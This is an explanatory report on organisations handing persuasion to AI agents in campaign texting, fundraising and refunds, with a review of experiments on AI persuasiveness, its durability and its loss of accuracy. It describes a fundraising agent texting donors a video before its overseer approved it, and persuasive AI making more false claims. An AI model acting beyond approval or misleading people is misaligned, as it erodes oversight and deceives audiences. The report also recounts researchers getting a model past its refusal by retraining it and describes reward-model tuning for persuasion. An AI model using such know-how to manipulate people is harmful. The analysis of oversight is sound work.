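# Delegating persuasion and stakeholder communication to AI systems: accountability and human oversight

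## What does it mean to hand persuasion over to an AI system?

An organisation hands persuasion over to an AI system when it lets software hold conversations meant to change what people think or do, without an employee writing each message. Election campaigns in the United States use such systems to text voters, universities use them to write to alumni who might donate, and shops use them to answer customers who want a refund. The software is an AI agent, a system that holds conversations and takes steps towards a goal someone has given it. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce new text in response to its input.

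Bulk persuasion and much of its automation predate AI agents. Twilio's *Voting In The Inbox* describes an earlier generation of campaign texting in which software loaded a script and a contact, an organiser pressed send, and the next contact came up, hundreds of times in a few minutes. The organiser decided almost nothing, but a person had written the script and the campaign knew what was in it. An AI agent instead composes each reply from what the other person has just written. People at the organisation approve the material it draws on and the instructions it follows, but usually nobody there reads its messages before it sends them.

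### A campaign texting agent, step by step

The AI agents now texting voters ahead of the November 2026 midterms are one example that has been described in detail, though mostly by the people who sell the agents. Two firms come up repeatedly in these accounts: Convos, which runs the software, and Vector Political, a Democratic consultancy that tailors agents for campaigns.

Delegating persuasion to an AI system starts with a list of people to contact. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million people it regarded as undecided, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The first text introduced its sender as "a virtual assistant" and offered answers about Taylor's record.

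Accounts differ on who sends the first message. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, Republican strategist Eric Wilson says that in almost all cases a human writes and sends it, and the AI steps in once the recipient engages. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes an agent that sends out the "starter texts" itself. The disagreement may be partly a matter of wording, since somebody has to decide what a text to a million phones will say, even if a machine transmits it. The delegated part begins when a recipient replies, which most never do.

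The agent's replies draw on a knowledge base, the set of documents the campaign has approved: the candidate's biography, platform, speeches, press releases and event details. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Convos co-founder Tom Carroll says the agent "will only ever discuss that information". Vendors often say they "train" an agent on such documents, but this need not involve changing the language model itself. In the common design, software finds the passages relevant to the voter's question and gives them to the model along with the conversation so far. Carroll also told Wisconsin Public Radio that Convos differs from ChatGPT because it relies solely on the client's data. That claim needs some care, because the restriction governs where the facts should come from, but a language model still writes the sentences and can misstate an approved document.

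Along with the documents, the agent receives instructions about manner and aim. Vector instructs its agent to imitate deep canvassing, in which a canvasser spends a long time drawing out a person's own experiences, with empathy, before connecting them to the issue. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the in-person version the gold standard for durably changing attitudes on polarising topics, and notes that going door to door is costly. That cost makes automation appealing. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, described to CBS News a woman who texted with an agent for 30 to 45 minutes and then began to write about coming to terms with her parents' racism. No one at Vector had written the agent's questions for her. When it asked why she had shared so much, she answered that she had never told anyone before and that it had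 asked the right questions.

Before Vector sends a reply, a second bot checks it for incorrect information, which adds a short delay. The existence of this check does not establish how many errors it catches. During the conversation, Convos' system gives the voter a support score from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). Campaign staff use the score to decide which voters to pursue.

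Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", receives every chat with a summary and a score. His campaign plans to have human phone bankers follow up. Parsi himself called voters whom the system had ranked as strongly opposed to him, which is nearly the opposite of what the score is for. How to use the score was his decision, and another candidate could have used it to make sure the campaign never contacted those voters again.

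### Who is speaking, and for whom

In the Wisconsin case, Defend Our Courts was the deployer, the organisation on whose behalf the agent speaks. Convos was the vendor, the firm that builds and runs the agent. The audience was the million or so voters on the list. Behind the vendor there is normally a developer, the company that trained the underlying language model. CBS News says the technology is similar to that behind Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, but neither CBS nor Wisconsin reporters name the company whose model wrote the texts. Taylor, the candidate the texts were meant to help elect, had none of these four roles. Her campaign said it could not control the activity of outside groups.

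A campaign may use one vendor or rely on several companies. *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan paid $170,000 to a single vendor, Daisychain. Convos works with some campaigns directly and with others through consultancies such as Vector. A rival product, IONCandidate, connects one company's AI to the text-message network of another, Subtext. A deployer that wants to know why its agent wrote a particular sentence may have to ask a consultancy, which asks a software firm, which probably rents its model from another company.

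### Which decisions people stop making

"Using AI to communicate" covers arrangements that have little in common. Each is best understood by asking which decision a person no longer makes.

People give up the least control when an AI system drafts a message and a person sends it, because the person still decides the final wording. Political consultants already have AI write first drafts of speeches and social media statements, as Matt Lusty of the firm Election Hive told Deseret News (2026).

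When replies are scripted, nobody decides to answer a particular voter, but a person has written every word the voter can receive. For example, Prompt.io's *The Political Texting Platform Built for Winning* shows a mock-up of an election-day text to 45,000 people that asks each to reply YES after voting. A simple rule could then send a thank-you that a staff member wrote the week before.

Convos' and Vector's agents also choose the argument. Campaign staff set the candidate's position on police reform, but the software decides whether to mention it to a given voter and what to connect it to. This replaces the canvasser's judgement about what would matter to the person at the door.

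Texting agents of the kind Wilson describes wait for a reply, but some fundraising agents also choose whom to contact and when. Givzey, a vendor, supplies universities with a "virtual engagement officer" that writes to donors by text and email. The one at the Illinois Institute of Technology is called Scarlet and has had a portfolio of 709 prospective donors, who are told that it is not a real person and can ask for a human instead, as Vezner reports in *Illinois Tech a Frontrunner in AI Fundraising*. Staff decide who belongs in the portfolio, and the agent decides what to send them and when. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025), Susan Lewers, who oversees Scarlet, recalled "a moment of panic" when the agent put together a year-end video and texted it to everyone before she had seen it. The video used approved content and she was pleased with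 it, but nobody at the university had decided to contact those donors that day. Givzey's *As Planned Giving Departments Face a Capacity Crisis* advertises that each agent in a sister product, which cultivates bequests, can handle a thousand prospects with 10 to 15 minutes of a manager's time a week, or less than a second per prospect each week.

Refunds and promises are different because they commit the organisation. The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, discusses a refund agent in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The agent has to apply the customer's statutory rights, and any more generous terms the shop has offered, to an individual return. The shop pays out if the agent approves the claim. If the agent overlooks an extended returns period, which is the regulator's own example of a fault, a customer doesn't get money the shop had promised.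 In both cases, no clerk has judged whether the claim qualifies.

Finally, a system can revise its approach based on results. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text for Facebook. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards outputs that get higher rewards. Meta based AdLlama's rewards on the past performance of real advertisements, so nobody had to form a view about why one phrasing works better than another. IONCandidate's makers promise something similar for voters. According to Subtext, the system adds every exchange to the individual's voter file and builds target groups from the conversations, so that targeting improves as they accumulate.

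Each of these arrangements does not necessarily include the ones before it. AdLlama learned from results while only offering variations on text that a human advertiser had written. A refund agent can bind the company without learning anything. An organisation can also hand over much of its strategy while people still hold every conversation. Volunteers for Swing Left, a progressive group, knock on doors and record voice memos afterwards, and AI analyses hundreds of the memos to help campaigns shape their messages, the Hindustan Times reports.

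### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion in the broad sense is any attempt to change a belief, attitude or action through communication. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) divides it by method into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers evidence and reasons, and it works only if these survive the other person's scrutiny. Manipulation works by undermining that scrutiny. Deception is a type of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws the line slightly differently, defining manipulation as influencing people towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

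The difference matters in the case of the woman who wrote about her parents. Santalucia says the agent told her at the start that it was a digital assistant, and nothing in his account suggests that it told her anything false or made a bad argument. The first definition therefore gives little reason to object. But she may not have realised that campaign staff might read her story, or that software might turn it into a number. If she did not, she was not fully aware of what was happening, and the second definition gives some reason to object.

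The word "deliberate" is also hard to apply. Lusty told Deseret News that in 2024 he asked ChatGPT whom to vote for as a "MAGA Republican", and that it recommended a candidate because of a Trump endorsement the candidate did not have. A voter who believed this would have been as misled as if someone had lied to them. But it seems unlikely that anyone intended it, so it would count as an error under the strict definition. A campaign that learned its own agent was making such an error and didn't correct it would have a much weaker excuse.

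### How to tell whether anyone was persuaded

A persuasive effect is the average change that the persuader caused, and measuring it requires a comparison with people the persuader did not reach. Researchers divide participants at random into a group that talks with the agent and a control group that does not, or that talks with it about something unrelated. Then they ask both groups the same question:

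persuasive effect = average outcome in the treated group − average outcome in the control group

Suppose both groups begin at an average of 50 on a 100-point scale of support for a candidate. A week later, the people who talked with the agent average 54. The control group has also risen, to 51, perhaps because the candidate had a good debate. Subtracting the control group's 1-point rise from the other group's 4-point rise gives an effect of 3 points. Random assignment justifies the subtraction because, with enough participants, it makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation.

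A support score records where the software places one person. It can look like the same measurement because it also often runs from 0 to 100, but it doesn't estimate where that person would have stood without the conversation, and it exists only for people who chose to reply. A vendor's conversion figures have the same weakness. Subtext reports that nearly 14% of the people who engaged with one IONCandidate campaign became donors. Someone willing to chat with a campaign by text may well have been about to give anyway, and only a comparison with a randomly chosen group that received no texts could show whether the texts made a difference.

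In a randomised comparison over ten weeks and nearly 35,000 advertisers, Meta's researchers found that AdLlama raised the rate at which people clicked on ads by 6.7%. That is a relative change, so if 3 people in 100 clicked before, about 3.2 would click afterwards, a gain of 0.2 percentage points. Clicking on an ad is also a much smaller step than changing one's mind.

### Answering for the agent, and watching it

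Accountability means being obliged to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a narrower, legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty. The Competition and Markets Authority tells British businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another firm built the agent, and that a breach of consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A shop can incur this liability even if nobody there can explain why the agent wrote what it did. Conversely, a candidate whose agent insults a voter may have broken no law but still have to answer for the insult to reporters and voters.

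People can oversee an agent before it sends a message, during the conversation, or afterwards. With prior approval, a person clears each message before it goes out. Lewers does not ask for this from Scarlet because she would not ask to read her human fundraisers' emails either. With live supervision, a person watches the conversation and can step in, as Santalucia could when he followed the exchange about the woman's parents live. With later review, a person checks the record. Parsi's staff can do this with their transcripts, and Scarlet writes Lewers a weekly report.

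## How persuasive are AI systems compared with skilled people, and how long does it last?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and that one system could not match the professional debaters it faced. More recent systems have rivalled or beaten online crowd workers. But few campaigns would choose a random crowd worker to speak for them, and those results did not show how AI compares with people who are good at persuasion.

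Hackenburg and colleagues, most of them at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), found in experiments that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers in text conversations. Most of the effect had gone when they surveyed the same people months later.

### The contest with skilled people

The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because it gives favorable results.

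In three of the four experiments, participants first rated how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions, on a scale from 0 to 100. A web application then paired each participant at random with an AI system, a human persuader or, in the control group, a version of ChatGPT that discussed a non-political topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. Each pair exchanged messages for two to ten turns, typically six over about 14 minutes, and the participant then rated the policy again. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

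The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. They began with 132 ordinary workers from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. To find better persuaders, they held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers competed across 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and four of whom had been world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions everyone would argue, and the researchers paid them to study the issues beforehand. Another 19 participants were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

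The four best performers in each skilled group won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 times their effect relative to the AI's, so a debater who was half as persuasive as the AI would get £7.50. The debaters' bonuses averaged about £8.50.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
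|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | About 3 hours of conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues supplied a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points on average. The data are reasonably compatible with a lead over the debaters of 3.1 to 6.1 points (the 95% confidence interval), so chance is a poor explanation for it. The AI systems' lead over champion debaters was also larger than the 3.6-point gap between champion debaters and random laypeople. The canvassers, at £140 an hour, did about as well as the tournament winners, perhaps because years of canvassing don't help much with typing out arguments about policy.

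A group average could conceal a few people who are more persuasive than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for such people in 318 individual estimates, which count 43 debaters twice because they returned for a later experiment. The best person scored 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments. The estimation method pulls each person's result towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader, so the researchers repeated the analysis without that adjustment. Three people then scored significantly above the AI, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone. Each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person's ability precisely. The analysis could therefore have missed someone slightly better than the AI, but there is no sign of anyone far better.

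Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The AI's lead held on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. It was modestly larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 for those who knew more).

### Coaching the humans and slowing the machine

If the AI had better techniques, skilled people might be able to copy them. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore invited the debaters back, and 43 came. They spent two four-hour sessions using a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with the AI, read its instructions, and review their old transcripts to see how much each conversation had changed the other person's view. At any point in a transcript, they could ask what the AI would have written.

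Coaching led the debaters to write 19% longer messages and make 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have improved at all. The AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. (The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with the AI systems in their own experiment.) The coaching lasted only eight hours, and more might have helped, but the debaters already had nearly nine years of competitive experience on average and had every reason to try.

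In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers then handicapped the AI by making it wait an average of 92 seconds and aim for 51 words.

Adding a delay is easy, but language models follow instructions about length only loosely. The researchers corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day:

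new target = (debaters' average length − share of conversations completed × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share completed)

Suppose the debaters' average is 51 words, and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. The formula gives (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. If the model writes 45-word messages from then on, its final average will be 51.

When the AI was limited to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points, even though conversations with both had about the same number of turns. This is fairly strong evidence that the lead came from the AI's ability to write more, and so fit in more factual claims, rather than from a subtler grasp of psychology.

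An agent that texts voters can hardly send 294 words at a time without looking odd, so the slowed AI's results may be a better guide to what such an agent would achieve. Those results are still strong, because the slowed AI tied with coached international debaters, and no campaign can staff its phones with thousands of people that skilled.

To keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and they also stopped the persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. They acknowledge that this may have slowed people down. The AI's advantage seems to come from its volume and speed, so a volunteer with prepared answers might have come closer to matching it, but the researchers did not test this.

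### From opinions to money

People who change their opinion on a survey do not always act on it. An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found that conversations with AI made people more willing to sign real petitions. However, the effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and conversations packed with information were less effective at producing action than at changing minds. The AI's success at arguing about policy therefore did not guarantee that it could raise money.

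In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. They chose this charity to suit the 18 human canvassers, who came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had performed best in the earlier experiments. The researchers told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

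People who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence (6.6 percentage points) more of their bonus than the control group, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the two effects is more certain, at 14.7 pence with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. More people gave something after talking with the AI, and those who gave were more generous.

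Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. They rated it higher on everything else the researchers asked about too, so some of the difference may just reflect goodwill from people it had persuaded.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) offers some evidence that AI systems can match people at written persuasion, without conversation. In two experiments, appeals written by language models drew donations comparable to or higher than those written by people. In one of the experiments, however, the human writers were laypeople with a financial incentive, who are weaker competition than professional canvassers.

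The stakes in the AppcoUK experiment were also very low, since participants were deciding what to do with a pound the researchers had just given them. A charity would care more about whether an agent can persuade someone to make a large gift or a monthly payment from their own account, and neither experiment shows that.

### Candidates and campaign advertisements

People may hold their views on ten assorted policies loosely. Their choice between presidential candidates ought to be harder to shift, and in the United States it was. About two months before the 2024 election, David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or for Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Nature, December 2025). The conversations had three rounds of messages and lasted about six minutes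 (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*; Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*).

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026, for Cornell University) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, gives the second figure as 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, and neither article explains the difference. Rand told Scientific American that a couple of points is "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

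The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians in the week before the April 2025 federal election, and with 2,118 Poles in the two weeks before their presidential election that May. In both countries the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, which Rand called "shockingly large". The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had less left to learn about Trump and Harris. Vargiu and Nai report a double-digit effect in another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This is consistent with that explanation, since few voters had probably thought much about the subject. In the candidate experiments, the chatbots did more to win over opponents than to strengthen the support of voters who already backed their candidate.

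None of these experiments included a human persuader. Accounts of the study say that the American effect was about four times that of a political advertisement, but the advertising figure comes from experiments that other researchers ran during the 2016 and 2020 elections. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object that such comparisons mix different participants and settings, so they tested human and AI persuaders in the same experiment.

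In August 2025, researchers recruited 12,988 Americans and asked many of them whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate arguing that they should, others chatted with one of four AI models, and a control group watched something unrelated. The video raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. These figures can't be compared directly with Hackenburg and colleagues' 13 points, which measure average movement along a scale rather than the change in the share of people who support a policy.

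Chen and colleagues planned the same test for an argument against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. They instead used a human result from one of their earlier studies, adjusted for differences between the participants. This gave 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots, but the comparison is much less reliable than the one on immigration.

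Their earlier study, which used an older model in a similar setting, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. They infer that newer models persuade better. In a second experiment that November, with no human videos, they compared models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of participants to its side, Grok 4 moved 11.8%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 fell in between. A deployer's choice of model could therefore matter about as much as the choice between a chatbot and a video.

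The video was at a disadvantage, however, because it lasted a minute at most and gave everyone the same message, while a typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns and could answer objections. The comparison is fair for a campaign deciding whether to spend money on advertisements or on an agent, since those are the products on offer. But it does not show that the AI is a better advocate than the person in the video, who could not respond to viewers.

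### What is left after a month, and after ten

According to Vargiu and Nai, about a third of the effect in the American candidate experiment remained a month later. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about half of the effect remained after a month in a British experiment on policy issues.

Hackenburg and colleagues followed up much later, writing to everyone who had taken part in September 2026. For the three experiments on policy, 2,782 people rated their views again five to ten months after their conversations, most often after about ten. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but people who had talked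 with the AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with a human.

The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect over time as the humans did. There was some reason to expect its effect to fade faster, because long messages that arrive instantly leave little time to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last.

Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that inattentive participants, or participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear, can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That seems right about the 1.9 points that lasted. The argument applies less to the other 11 points, some of which may have reflected politeness rather than real persuasion that later wore off.

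The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months later, when participants received a new £1 bonus they could donate from. This was true both for those who had talked with the AI and for the canvassers' group.

How much this fading matters depends on when the deployer needs the person to act. If someone donates at the end of a conversation, the charity keeps the money even after the effect fades, and loses only the prospect of another unprompted gift. But a campaign that talks to voters in January will have very little effect left by November. It would do better to talk to them in the last week before the election, or several times, although nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

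### What paid conversations between strangers leave out

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and those in the British ones were paid about £12 an hour to stay and chat, whereas someone who gets a campaign text can ignore it. People who would never sign up for a study may also respond differently once they are in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found the lead across many subgroups, which is reassuring, but every subgroup consisted of people who had signed up.

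The persuaders and participants were also strangers. Much persuasion by text is between people who know each other, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such messages can be unusually effective. None of the 19 canvassers had the kind of relationship that a university fundraiser has with a donor they have known for ten years. The persuaders also did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who might have done better than debaters.

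Canvassing is mostly spoken, but the canvassers had to persuade in text, which suits a language model better than it suits them. They might narrow the gap on a doorstep, where the other person can see and hear them. The evidence that Hackenburg and colleagues cite gives this idea only limited support, since political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and skilled listening did not increase persuasion in video calls.

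Finally, nobody in these conversations was arguing for the other side, whereas a real campaign has opponents who can attack the AI's credibility as well as its arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economic policy. It was less persuasive with those who had first read a warning that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed.

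## What makes them persuasive, and what does the pressure to persuade do to honesty?

An AI system's persuasiveness could come from its size, how its developer trained it, the instructions it receives, or what it knows about the person it is talking to. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that varied all of these, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. As in Hackenburg's later contest with debaters and canvassers, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which here lasted nine minutes on average. Training and instructions mattered most, and the changes that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

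### Training, instructions and size

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then adjust it to hold conversations and follow instructions, a stage called post-training. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version. The two are probably the same size, so the difference most likely comes from post-training, but Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed.

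The researchers also tried post-training models solely for persuasion. In one method, they trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, but this produced no measurable gain. The other method used a reward model, a second AI model that scores the first one's output. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the other person's opinion. At every turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score.

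The reward model worked well on open models, which anyone can download and modify. It raised the effect of one small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign with a modest budget could do the same, and no developer could stop it. The gains were smaller for commercial models, perhaps because their 12 drafts resemble each other, so the reward model has less to choose from.

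| What changed | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward model chooses each reply (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model chooses each reply (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to provide information | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (projected) |
| Information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

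Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions by up to 27%. Model size had a smaller effect, and among commercial models it had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are probably larger than GPT-4o, but the newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both.

Results from training differ between studies. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found that imitation helped and further training on preferences did not. They assigned 835 Americans to read either neutral texts or texts by one of four models on ten divisive issues. A small Llama model trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the same model without that training. Another round of training, on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments, added only 0.03. It is too early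 to conclude that one method is generally better, because this study differed from Hackenburg and colleagues' work in two ways. Participants read texts instead of having conversations, and the preference training changed the model itself, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model only chose among a model's drafts.

Dalmiere and colleagues started with a model modified to refuse fewer requests, but it still refused when they asked it to make a text more persuasive. It complied only after they trained it on conspiracy websites.

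### Facts beat deep canvassing

Deployers can rarely retrain a commercial model, but they can always write its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the AI one of eight instructions. The simplest was "Be as persuasive as you can", and the others described particular strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. The second-best instruction beat the simplest by only 1.4 points.

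Deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction. This is a concern for Vector Political, whose texting agent imitates deep canvassing. But the researchers measured opinions immediately after a short conversation, and deep canvassing is known for producing lasting changes. They also point out that the technique may work better for people than for AI, for instance if listeners doubt that a machine has empathy. Vector therefore has reason to test its approach against a plainer one, but not yet to abandon it.

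The researchers attribute the persuasiveness of facts to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation, whether true or false. They used GPT-4o to count the claims in about 91,000 conversations, and on a sample its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. When told to provide information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, so going from 10 claims to 25 would predict a gain of 4.5 points.

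The same pattern appeared in the training experiments. Where the reward model raised persuasion substantially, it also added about one claim per conversation, without being instructed to look for claims. Overall, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

This evidence is strong but indirect. The researchers randomly assigned instructions and models, but not the number of claims, so an instruction to provide facts could also have made the AI sound more confident or stay closer to the subject. A later study found that the AI lost its lead over debaters when it had to write short, slow messages, which fits the explanation, although shortening messages also changes more than the number of claims.

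### More claims, and more of them false

To check accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web search score each of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample, its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, a fairly lenient standard, and 81% of the claims passed.

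A smaller share of the AI's claims were accurate when it was told to provide information, which was the most persuasive instruction. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

Post-training mostly shows the same trade-off. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The reward model made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations, however, raised accuracy by 4.9 points and barely increased persuasion.

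The researchers also estimated what would happen if a deployer combined the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personal information. Opinions would move by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across the conditions they tested. The AI would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. Multiplying these averages gives a rough idea of what a listener would hear:

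inaccurate claims, average system = 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9

inaccurate claims, most persuasive system = 22.5 × 0.30 ≈ 6.8

The number of accurate claims would also rise, from about 4.7 to 15.8, so a listener who talked with the most persuasive system would hear about three times as many true claims and about seven times as many false ones.

The AI's false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims than the cause of its persuasiveness. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its inaccuracy rose by 2.5 points compared with the ordinary instruction to inform, and it was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. That rise is too small to show much either way. Inaccurate claims were also not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Making many claims may lead to false ones because a model soon uses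 up the well-known facts in favour of a position and has to use ones it knows less well.

These models date from May 2025 or earlier, and they drew mostly on what they had learned in training. A knowledge base like the one Convos uses ought to reduce errors, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test that design. They report that in the later contest with debaters and canvassers, some newer AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

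### Listeners barely notice

In the later contest, false claims seemed to do little damage to the speaker's credibility, which makes them more of a problem. After each conversation, participants rated how strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of false claims was 0.05, close to zero. Participants who had heard more inaccurate claims felt that they had learned a lot, as did those who had heard more accurate claims.

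Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. This gives no sign that honesty helps a persuader, at least within a single conversation. But it doesn't prove that a false claim persuades as well as a true one, because nobody randomly assigned true or false claims.

People become more sceptical when given a reason. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that the warning about ChatGPT's political bias reduced its effect by 28%, but the claims people discounted were corrections of their own misconceptions. Listeners seem able to distrust a speaker in general, but that is of little use if they can't tell which of its claims are wrong.

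### Does it help to know the person?

Personalisation, or microtargeting, means adapting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient. The public began to worry about it after claims that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used it in Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership and in that year's American presidential election. A language model makes personalisation easy because it can write a different argument for every voter on a list.

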